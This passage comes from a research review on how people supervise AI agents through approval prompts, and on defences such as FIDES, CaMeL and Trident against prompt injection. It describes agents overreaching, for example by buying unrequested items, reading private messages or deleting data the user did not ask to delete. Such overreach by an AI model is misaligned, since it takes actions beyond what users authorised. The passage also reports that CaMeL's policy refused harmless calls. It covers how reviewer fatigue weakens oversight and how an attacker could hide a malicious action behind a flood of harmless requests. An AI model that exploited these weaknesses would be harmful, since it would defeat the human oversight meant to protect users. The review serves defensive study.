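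People in the older studies also wanted to get on with their tasks. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. Agent users may feel more pressure to approve, because denying a request can leave a long task half finished, while turning back from a website means missing only one page.

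Agent users also know less about what they are approving. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) points out that classic warnings concern a person's own browsing, while an approval dialog may be the user's only view of what an agent is about to do. Someone who has just opened an installer knows why Windows is showing a prompt, but a user may not know why an agent is requesting permission to run an unfamiliar command. That user could respond by reading more carefully or by trusting the agent, and the older studies don't establish which is more common.

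Their percentages don't transfer to approval requests either. Browser warnings are written to discourage people from continuing, whereas approval requests often contain no recommendation. People in the search experiments knew what they were looking for, but an agent's user has no list of forbidden objects and has to compare the proposed action with what they meant. A second chance reduced misses in Fleck and Mitroff's experiments, but an agent's user gets one only if the agent can undo the action, which it can't do after sending an email.

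## Do people who supervise AI agents approve without checking?

Some do, although the best-known figure on the subject doesn't prove it, and many people who do check still miss harmful actions. Fatigue can lead someone to approve a request they should have refused. So can trust, because people check less when an agent has behaved well so far, which can be sensible. Some requests also contain too little information for even a careful reader to judge.

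These explanations predict different things. Fatigue should make people worse at catching harmful actions over a session and better after a rest. Trust should grow as the agent builds a good record and drop after a visible mistake. If requests are uninformative, people should miss harmful actions from the first prompt.

### The 93% approval rate

Anthropic's 2026 article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and took it as a sign that many users were approving prompts by reflex.

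As with older warnings, if most requests are harmless, a high approval rate is weak evidence that people approve without checking. The share of harmful requests that people approve is a better measure. Harmful requests are probably rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify about a million tool calls, 0.8% of which appeared irreversible. Users presumably wanted many of those, such as emails to customers.

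Anthropic also compared permission prompts with plans, in which Claude describes what it intends to do and asks for approval. Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, so they don't accept everything the agent shows them. But someone may reject a plan simply because they want changes or prefer another approach, so even people who read every permission prompt would probably reject more plans than prompts.

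The rate also leaves out actions that people let through without seeing them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. About 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

### A planted dangerous command

In an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, Anthropic measured how often people approve a harmful request from an AI agent. The testers worked with the agent in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

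Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the fall, but it can't easily explain why about 83% of testers missed the command near the start, unless they brought a habit of approving from earlier work. Trust could also explain the fall, since each harmless prompt is evidence that the next one will be harmless. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If hasty testers got through more prompts, they would be overrepresented among those who saw the command late.

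Anthropic ran the experiment while deciding whether to make its automated reviewer the default, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose. Both are reasons to be cautious about the exact percentage, but the result is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 93%. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those that used manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database. The rate in ordinary use is probably far lower, because flagged sessions are unusual.

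### Yan's simulated day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people who don't work in software. In August 2026, 113 US residents supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's goals required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for.

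Yan compared three designs:

- 34 people approved or denied all 18 actions.
- 44 people had help from a model, which let eight actions through and passed on the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach.
- 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

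The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when the assistant asked about it.

| Overreach action | Asked about everything | Screened by a model | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
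| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who decided on every action took about eight seconds per request and approved 94.1% of the required requests but 40.3% of the overreach requests, so they were clearly telling the two apart. Their overall approval rate was 73% because more than a third of the requests were overreach. If only one request in 100 had been overreach, the same approval rates for each type would have given an overall rate of 93.6%, almost exactly Anthropic's first figure, even with about 60% of overreach refused. In practice they might have refused less of it, because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare.

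Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport, and excluding that action lowers the approval rate from 40% to 32%. Better evidence of lapses comes from questions participants answered before the simulated day about what an assistant should do on its own. In the group with rules, participants approved 24 of the 56 overreach requests that concerned something they had earlier answered with "never". Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details, but Yan couldn't determine why they approved.

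The results give little evidence that fatigue was the main cause. People who had help from the model saw only ten requests, seven of them overreach, yet they approved slightly more overreach than people who saw all 18. But 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, and Yan doesn't report whether approvals rose over the session.

### Why rules didn't help

Setting rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. But people who set rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). They also blocked about 14 points less than people who had help from the model, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

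Participants put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), and then approved two thirds of the overreach requests they received. They approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and no required ones, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known this in advance, so "ask" may have seemed reasonable.

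It is unclear why people with rules approved more. Some had blocked whole categories with "never", which removed requests they would probably have refused. This could inflate the 67% approval rate in the table. It can't explain the weaker protection overall, because that comparison covers every overreach action, including those the rules settled automatically. About 60% of these actions went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Yet people in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

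The study took participants about 11 minutes, and no real money or messages were at stake. Assignment to groups was only partly random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the group with rules. Among the randomly assigned participants, the gap between those who set rules and those who decided on everything was 25 points, but only 16 of them had set rules. The designs also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show that writing rules makes people more permissive.

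### Many people turn the prompts off

Both experiments required people to answer prompts, but real users can often switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, posted between February 2024 and March 2026, of agents misusing file access. In 158 of them, someone had suffered confirmed harm, such as an erased drive. The rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

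The researchers judged that user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompts contained too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains, so even an attentive user can't judge the request without opening the file.

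The reports are therefore better evidence about missing or uninformative prompts than about rubber-stamping. The researchers had no separate category for people who approved a clear prompt without reading it, and few people would admit to that in public. The reports also can't show how often automatic approval causes harm, because people don't usually post about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

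Zhong, Liao and colleagues attribute the use of automatic approval to fatigue, since manual approval can mean hundreds of prompts per session. Trust is also a plausible reason. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent by stepping in when something needs correcting.

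That may be true, but interruptions are weak evidence that people are watching for danger. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason for interrupting was to give the agent missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People who no longer get prompts also have to interrupt to say things they could previously have said while denying a request. People who reach 750 sessions probably had good experiences with the agent, so part of the difference may have existed from the start.

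### Reviewing code that agents wrote

The longest record of how individual reviewers change comes from code review, in which a person examines finished work before it becomes part of a project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents on GitHub. The data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

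The researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early half to 36.8% in the late half, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. When they divided the reviews into tenths by experience, approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. The average number of comments on specific lines of code also fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words in them fell by 28%.

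About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change. Even in the last tenth, most reviews were comments without a verdict rather than approvals.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Reviewers had learned from experience that the agents' code was good enough to approve more often.
- A growing backlog delayed reviews and eventually pushed people towards approval. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.
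- Reviewers had become habituated and inspected the code less closely.

They favour habituation, probably made worse by workload, as the explanation for rising approval rates, because the reviewers whose rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. They argue that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more often but inspect the code just as thoroughly.

This argument has a weakness, because reviewers often write comments to point out problems. If the code improved, they would comment less and approve more, even if they were paying just as much attention. The researchers had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the year.

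The researchers looked for other causes of the rise in approval of agents' code. Pull requests didn't become noticeably smaller, and a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. Approval of human-written code in the same projects didn't rise, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient about everything. In January, people approved agents' code 7 points less often than human code, and by June they approved it about 10 points more often. But well-founded trust would also produce a growing preference for agents' code, and maintainers may have learned which tasks to give an agent.

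### What users say about their own checking

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

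One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". This could be fatigue or trust, and the interviewee may not know which. Others gave clearer reasons. One found it exhausting to read and approve each request, and about 32% of survey respondents said they supervised an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Another interviewee, who had a three-hour deadline, described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything.

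People also said they save their attention for requests that look risky. About 77% checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This is sensible, but it depends on recognising the risk from the prompt. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected.

People probably overstate how careful they are in these answers. Nearly half claimed to read requests carefully, while fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The groups and settings differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much people exaggerate. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because a tired or hurried person may approve an action many times without wanting the agent to do it automatically.

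### People can check and still miss the problem

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without evaluating it carefully. The users checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or the AI had done well before. Some did this deliberately, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others realised they hadn't checked carefully only after something went wrong. One of them discovered that an article the AI had cited didn't exist.

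In the experiment that followed, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it contained a defect that the check didn't catch. The instructions explained that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code. In the 71 hidden-defect trials with usable results, participants fixed the defect only 28 times. After 79% of the failures to fix it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

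In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check. But in 23 cases, they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges, and the supplied example didn't reveal this. A participant who tested a charge followed by an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance when it should have been zero. Participants produced evidence like this in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

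Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, so their attention didn't simply decline over the session. Between the rounds, they saw how their first solutions had performed, so feedback or practice may have outweighed any fatigue.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. This fits an explanation based on trust better than one based on fatigue, because seeing a failure gives people a reason to be suspicious but doesn't let them rest. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

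Participants in this experiment could inspect, run and question the code for several minutes. A permission prompt usually offers less information, and people spend less time on it. The experiment shows that people can miss a defect even when they appear to check carefully, but its success rate doesn't apply to permission prompts.

### Requests triggered by taint

No published study appears to have measured how people respond to requests triggered by taint. The closest is *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), in which 80 volunteers made 960 approval decisions and some saw prompts that linked an action to the history of its data.

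Results from coding agents and Yan's simulated day may not transfer well to requests triggered by taint. A shell command can be visibly dangerous, and anyone can see that they didn't ask for a lounge pass. But a request triggered by taint concerns where data came from and what it influenced, which the action may not show. When Alex's agent asks to send Marco a reply, Alex has to compare it with Priya's email to see whether it reveals any sales figures. If a stranger's email persuaded the agent to change a supplier's bank details, the payment itself may look ordinary. Lack of information could therefore cause more of the mistakes with these requests than it did in Anthropic's experiment, where anyone who read the commands could see they were dangerous.

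Trust is also a less reliable guide, because a prompt injection can redirect an agent that has long behaved well. An agent's good record is useful evidence of its own tendency to make mistakes or overreach, but much weaker evidence of what it will do after reading an email from a stranger. The attacker can also choose an action that looks routine, whereas the harmful requests in these experiments came from researchers who had no reason to disguise them.

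## Can more approval requests make an agent less safe?

More approval requests can, in principle, make an agent less safe. They may bring more harmful actions to a person's attention, but they can also make the person so much worse at spotting them that more harmful actions get through. Simulations show how this could happen, but no published experiment appears to have tested it on people who supervise agents through long streams of requests.

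### Coverage and catch rate

An approval gate stops a harmful action only if the agent asks about it and the person refuses. This gives a simple formula:

share of harm stopped = coverage × catch rate

Coverage is the share of harmful actions that the agent asks about. The catch rate is the share of those requests that the person refuses. Adding requests can't lower coverage, but it may lower the catch rate through habituation, lack of time or the prevalence effect.

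Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, two of them harmful. A narrow gate requires approval for 20 actions, while a wide gate requires it for 800 because of overpropagated taint. If both gates cover the two harmful actions, those actions make up 10% of the narrow gate's requests and 0.25% of the wide gate's. The 780 extra requests are all for harmless actions, so they can't prevent any harm, and any attention they use up is wasted.

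A real narrow gate would probably miss some harmful actions. Suppose it covers 80% of them and the person catches 90% of those, so it stops 72% of harmful actions. The wide gate covers all of them, but the person catches only 30%, so it stops 30%. These rates are assumptions, not measurements. The wide gate stops fewer harmful actions than the narrow one whenever its catch rate is below 72%, which is a fifth lower than the narrow gate's 90%.

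That one-fifth limit depends only on the narrow gate's 80% coverage, so it still holds if the 90% catch rate is too high, which it probably is. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people who made only 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions, caught between 45% and 76% of the unsafe actions, depending on the interface. At a 45% catch rate, the narrow gate would stop 36% of the harm, and the wide gate would need a catch rate above 36% to do better.

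In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers refused dangerous commands about 70% less often after 50 or more prompts than early in a session. A drop that large would easily favour the narrow gate, though repetition may not explain all of it.

Some people respond to too many approval requests by switching them off, as in many of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed. Coverage then falls to zero for those users. If more than 28% of users switch off the wide gate and nobody switches off the narrow one, the wide gate stops less than 72% of the harm, even if the remaining users catch everything.

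### Running out of time

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes *oversight saturation*, in which agents act too quickly and too often for their overseers to keep up. The overseers start to trust the agents' output too readily, and repeated requests wear down their scrutiny until they approve by reflex. Over time they may also lose the skills they need to judge the work. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can weaken in this way for a long time before a failure reveals it.

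Part of the problem is arithmetic. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output, proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewer's available time. People in Yan's experiment took about eight seconds per request. At that speed, 20 requests take less than three minutes and 800 take an hour and 47 minutes. Checking the history behind each action takes longer. The median decision took 38.6 seconds when people in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* had a full log of the agent's steps, and 800 such decisions would take 8.6 hours.

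Someone with an hour for 800 requests has 4.5 seconds for each, and may miss harmful ones even when not tired. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a similar effect among patent examiners. When a promotion cuts the time examiners have for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum number of reviews per person and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when the load exceeds it. They also suggest planting known-bad actions among the real requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would supply the missing number, the catch rate under normal working conditions. But planted actions also make harmful requests more common. Adding eight to the 800 requests would raise the harmful share from 0.25% to 1.2%, so the test might overstate how well reviewers do without planted actions.

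### A simulated reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models the argument most directly. It covers 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan labelled 42 of them by hand as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions that should be blocked. Turan deliberately included many hard cases, such as a disguised deletion command and harmless commands that look alarming.

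Fixed rules give each clear-cut action a risk score from 0 to 100, and a language model, Claude Haiku, scores the rest. The gate lets an action run if its score is below a threshold and otherwise requires a person's approval. Lowering the threshold therefore produces more approval requests.

Turan first looked for the best threshold without accounting for fatigue. The penalty was 1 point for asking about a safe action, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should be blocked. With Haiku's scores, asking about every action gave the lowest penalty, because the scores didn't separate safe from dangerous actions reliably enough to justify the risk of letting any through without asking.

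Turan then added a reviewer whose reliability falls with the number of requests. After ℓ requests, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, measured in requests. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further request, reaching 50% at the 50th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

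Turan classed all 83 actions that needed approval or blocking as dangerous, then counted how many got through at each threshold. An action could get through either because the gate didn't send it for review or because the tired reviewer approved it.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
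| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about everything was worse at all three capacities. These results come from a simulation, not a trial with people. Turan chose the formula for the reviewer rather than fitting it to data, and acknowledges that the pattern follows directly from assuming a reviewer who tires. In this simulation, a reviewer with a capacity of 125 would never tire, so asking about everything would let nothing through.

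The best shares aren't a guide for real agents either. About 66% of Turan's actions were dangerous, so any gate with good coverage had to request approval for most actions. If only two actions in 1,000 are harmful, a gate with useful risk scores could request approval for a far smaller share.

Fatigue alone also isn't enough to make extra requests harmful in this model. Even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of the dangerous actions, so if the gate chose actions at random, every additional request would raise the expected number caught. Sending fewer requests helps only if the gate can identify which ones to drop. With overpropagated taint, those are the requests for actions that no untrusted data influenced, because a prompt injection can't have caused them. If an agent could identify these requests, dropping them wouldn't reduce coverage against injections, but the user would lose some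 chances to notice overreach.

An attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding a malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. Turan simulated this attack against a reviewer with a capacity of 25. When the gate required approval for 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of approval, and longer streams raised this to about 80%. When the gate required approval for 26%, the attack always failed with streams shorter than about 100 actions, but its chance of approval still reached 80% at about 250. The simulation assumes that the malicious action itself scores high enough to require approval.

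Taint could make flooding easier. If an attacker's email taints the context early in a session, the agent asks for approval of nearly every later action, so the harmless requests come from the user's own routine work.

### How quickly attention recovers

Turan's reviewer never rests, and adding rest can reverse the result. The table applies the formula to the 800 requests from the wide gate, with a capacity of 25. It assumes that the harmful actions are equally likely at any point.

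| When the reviewer fully recovers | Average catch rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 24% |
| After every 200 requests | 38% |
| After every 100 requests | 56% |
| After every 50 requests | 87% |
| After every 25 requests | 100% |

The reviewer catches every harmful request among the narrow gate's 20, so with 80% coverage that gate stops 80% of the harm. The wide gate stops less if the reviewer recovers after every 100 requests, but more if the reviewer recovers after every 50. Which gate is safer therefore depends on how often reviewers rest and how much resting helps them, and Turan's model includes neither factor.

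Attention recovers to some extent after a break. *Human Auditory Detection and Discrimination Measured with the Pupil Dilation Response*, a study of responses to repeated sounds, treats this recovery as an established feature of habituation. In the five-day study of security warnings, attention recovered only partly overnight. Neither study shows how long an agent's user would need to rest. Rest may also do little about the prevalence effect, because harmful requests are just as rare after a break.

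Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which simulated people and AI sharing image-classification work. Its model assumes that people don't recover within a session but recover fully overnight. It also includes a warm-up, so in one example the person starts at 90% accuracy, soon peaks at 100% and later falls towards 70%. If approving actions requires a similar warm-up, a reviewer who very rarely receives requests would always be out of practice.

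### Has anyone measured the fall?

Turan suggests a study to measure how people's reliability in reviewing agents' actions changes with load, and believes it would produce the first such curve. Anthropic's early and late refusal rates are a rough substitute, but they don't show how individual reviewers change. Yu and colleagues followed individual code reviewers and found that the reviewers approved more over time, but the study had no measure of missed defects. Fatigue also isn't the only reason for a low catch rate, since Dissanayake and colleagues found that people missed most hidden defects in a session of only six tasks.

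A medical study by Ancker and colleagues comes closer to testing the whole argument. Its results imply that adding one more reminder to the typical three or so per visit would not have increased the total number that clinicians accepted. But the study compared different clinicians, and accepting a reminder isn't the same as catching an error.

A Japanese university hospital removed two types of prescription alert that together had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month. Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) report in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* that 55% of the doctors they surveyed sometimes dismissed alerts without examining them. One of the removed alerts had discouraged prescriptions of seven or more drugs, and the share of such prescriptions rose by about half a percentage point after the removal. The other had flagged powerful drugs, and prescriptions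 of those didn't rise. The researchers saw no patient harm linked to the change.

This suggests that the hospital lost little by removing the alerts, but not that safety improved. If the argument for fewer requests is right, doctors should have paid more attention to the alerts that remained, but Takizawa and colleagues didn't measure that.

### Fewer prompts and weaker protection in Yan's experiment

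In Yan's study, people who set their own rules saw fewer requests than people who decided on every action, but they also blocked less overreach. Most of the difference in blocking came from the rule-setters' lower catch rate, 33% compared with 60%. This seems to be evidence against the idea that more requests make an agent less safe, but the two groups differed in more than the number of requests.

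It is fairer to compare the group that decided on everything with the group that had help from a model, because both saw all seven overreach actions. The group with help saw ten requests and blocked 54% of the overreach, while the group that decided on everything saw 18 requests and blocked 60%.

Cutting the number of requests from 18 to 10 brought no visible benefit, even though it raised the share that were overreach from 39% to 70%. This counts against the claim that fewer requests always make people more careful. It doesn't refute the argument about long streams of mostly harmless requests, because nobody in the experiment faced one. Even Turan's simulated reviewer, with a capacity of 25, would have been fully reliable throughout Yan's simulated day.

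### What a narrow gate can miss

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that oversight of every action is already showing strain, and notes that Microsoft has argued for asking people to review only uncertain or higher-impact actions.

A narrow gate is safer only if its rule picks out the harmful actions. In the worked comparison, the narrow gate needs at least 33% coverage to match the wide one, because 33% × 90% is about 30%. That looks easy when the harm comes from an agent's ordinary mistakes. But an attacker who knows the rule can choose actions that don't trigger a request, such as a small payment or a message to a familiar address. A gate that covers 80% of accidental harm might then cover almost none of the deliberate harm, and even an attentive user can't reject actions they are never asked to approve.

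## Can untrusted data be kept out of the agent's context?

Untrusted data can stay out of the context if the user's request alone determines which tools the agent should call. The program stores the data elsewhere, and the agent passes it from tool to tool without reading it. The context stays trusted, so the data doesn't trigger approval requests for later actions. But if the data determines what the agent should do, the agent has to learn something about it. The program must then let the data have some influence on the agent, ask a person or abandon the task.

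### Hiding text behind a variable name

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) introduced the idea of splitting an assistant between two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, so a prompt injection that takes it over can't make it send or delete anything. An ordinary program carries material between the two and shows the privileged model only placeholder names, such as $VAR1.

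FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, combines this idea with labels. Suppose Alex asks an agent to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to Priya.

1. The agent fetches the emails. The program checks the label on each part of the result. If a part would taint the context, the program stores it in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
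2. The main model asks the quarantined model to summarise the variable. The program stores the summary in a second variable, which inherits the untrusted label.
3. The main model calls the messaging tool, with Priya as the recipient and the second variable as the message. The program inserts the text just before it makes the call.

The main model chose the tool and the recipient in a trusted context, so the call can pass the trusted-action check even though the message is untrusted. The main model can still read a variable's contents, but this taints the context as an ordinary read would.

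Hiding untrusted data protects the agent's choice of action but doesn't make the text accurate. A malicious email could make the quarantined model write an empty or false summary, and the agent would still send it to Priya. A stricter policy could require the message to be trusted as well, but then every summary of outside email would fail the check. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant worse to use. A single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model also defeats the design.

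### When the data decides what to do

Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if one fixed sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data contains. Let S(d) be the set of sequences that complete the task when the data is d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to all of these sets:

S(d₁) ∩ S(d₂) ∩ S(d₃) ∩ … ≠ ∅

Otherwise the task is *data-dependent*. Alex's summary is data-independent, because the agent fetches the emails, summarises them and sends the summary regardless of their content. Moving Thursday's meeting if a supplier has reported a delay is data-dependent, because the content of the supplier's email determines whether the agent changes the calendar.

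An agent that sees only variable names can't handle both versions of the email. Opening the email taints the agent's context, so moving the meeting then fails the trusted-action check. Without opening it, the agent doesn't know whether to move the meeting.

FIDES offers a partial solution. The main model can ask the quarantined model a question and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to one item from a list, and software enforces the format. A yes or no is too short to contain hidden instructions. But it is still untrusted, so the agent can act on it without approval only if the policy makes an exception for short answers, which amounts to relabelling them as trusted. The supplier could still move the meeting by falsely reporting a delay.

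Short answers work less well for more open-ended requests. If a user asks the agent to do everything on today's to-do list, the agent needs to know how many tasks there are and what each involves, but a list of permitted answers can cover only the tasks that somebody anticipated.

### How well FIDES did on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by hand into 77 data-independent tasks, 51 of which needed the quarantined model, and 20 data-dependent ones. The table shows results with OpenAI's o1 model and no attacker. A failed check blocked the action, with no option for a person to approve it.

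| Tasks | Data-dependent share | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5% | 70% | 48% | 65% |
| Travel | 10% | 82% | 75% | 68% |
| Banking | 44% | 96% | 38% | 56% |
| Messaging | 43% | 88% | 17% | 54% |

FIDES completed an average of 16 percentage points more tasks across the four sets than the plain agent with the same checks. With GPT-4o, the advantage was 8 points. Travel was the exception because the policy already allowed many travel tools to run in an untrusted context. The plain agent therefore lost little to the checks, while FIDES had the extra work of handling variables.

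FIDES still completed far fewer banking and messaging tasks than an agent without checks. Many of the banking failures were intended. Some tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which tainted the context and blocked the payment. In other cases, GPT-4o mixed up variable names or made unnecessary calls.

Hiding data can also leave a model acting on too little information. In one banking task, the user wanted a new password if there had been a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o decided that a payment was suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without opening the payment's hidden description. The action passed the check because the context was still trusted.

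Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the plain agent with GPT-4o and 21 against FIDES. The 21 succeeded because nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and acting on its contents. With the checks on, no real attack succeeded against either agent. The guarantee therefore comes from the checks, and hiding untrusted data in variables reduces the number of actions they block.

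Both models date from 2024, but newer ones haven't closed the gap. When Kolluri and colleagues ran FIDES again in 2026, it completed 50% of AgentDojo tasks without human help using o3-mini, 53% using o4-mini and 57% using GPT-5. (How often it needs help on the rest is a separate measure.)

*Trident* (2026), a November paper on a rival design, reports much lower figures for FIDES without approvals, 26% with GPT-4.1 and 38% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its tests used different models and a later release of FIDES. The policy may also have been stricter, since *Trident* mentions only trusted action, while Costa and colleagues also let some messages through under permitted flow. It isn't clear which difference matters most.

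### Tasks that leave the plan to the content

AgentDojo probably overstates how useful hiding untrusted data would be in practice, because few of its tasks depend on what the agent reads. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses a narrower test than Costa and colleagues and finds that only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan. A defence can score well on the others by keeping the agent to its initial plan.

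*Trident* tests the opposite case with a benchmark called ReplanInject, in which untrusted content determines part of the plan in 43 of 45 tasks. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to take care of whatever a caterer's email requests. Without approvals, FIDES completed 4.4% of these tasks with GPT-4.1 and 3.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design in which the main model writes a whole program before anything reads the data, did little better, at 7.4% and 8.9%. With GPT-4.1, its policy ended 574 of 1,215 runs by refusing a call because it depended on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from the attacker. Like the approval request for the lamington ingredients, these refusals aren't overpropagation.

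FIDES did much better when it could ask for approval and the user always said yes, completing 37% of ReplanInject runs under attack with GPT-4.1 and 75% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in 73% and 90% of its runs, respectively, the main model read text derived from untrusted data. After that, only the user's review could stop an injection from causing a harmful action, and about 6% of attacks succeeded when the user approved everything. On tasks like these, hiding untrusted data from the main model mostly postpones the approval requests until the model has to read it.

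Trident never shows untrusted text to the planning model. That model can submit only questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and the program counts each answer against a budget measured in bits. A yes or no uses one bit, and a choice among k options uses log₂ k bits, so picking one of eight suppliers uses three. Reporting whether an action succeeded can also use a bit. With a total budget of B bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2ᴮ sequences of actions, if everything else about the run stays the same. The answers don't taint the planning model's context, so labels can't build up there.

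Trident completed between 54% and 74% of ReplanInject runs under attack, depending on the model, again with a user who granted every request. On the 18 tasks where the content determined which actions to take, it completed only between 22% and 41%.

The limit on the attacker's choices is loose in practice. The median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for reports of success or failure. Even 24 bits allow almost 17 million sequences, and a single bit is enough to select a harmful action if the policy permits one. The budgets used in the tests were also too high to stop anything, and *Trident* attributes the protection instead to hiding untrusted data from the agent, the policy and the user's review.

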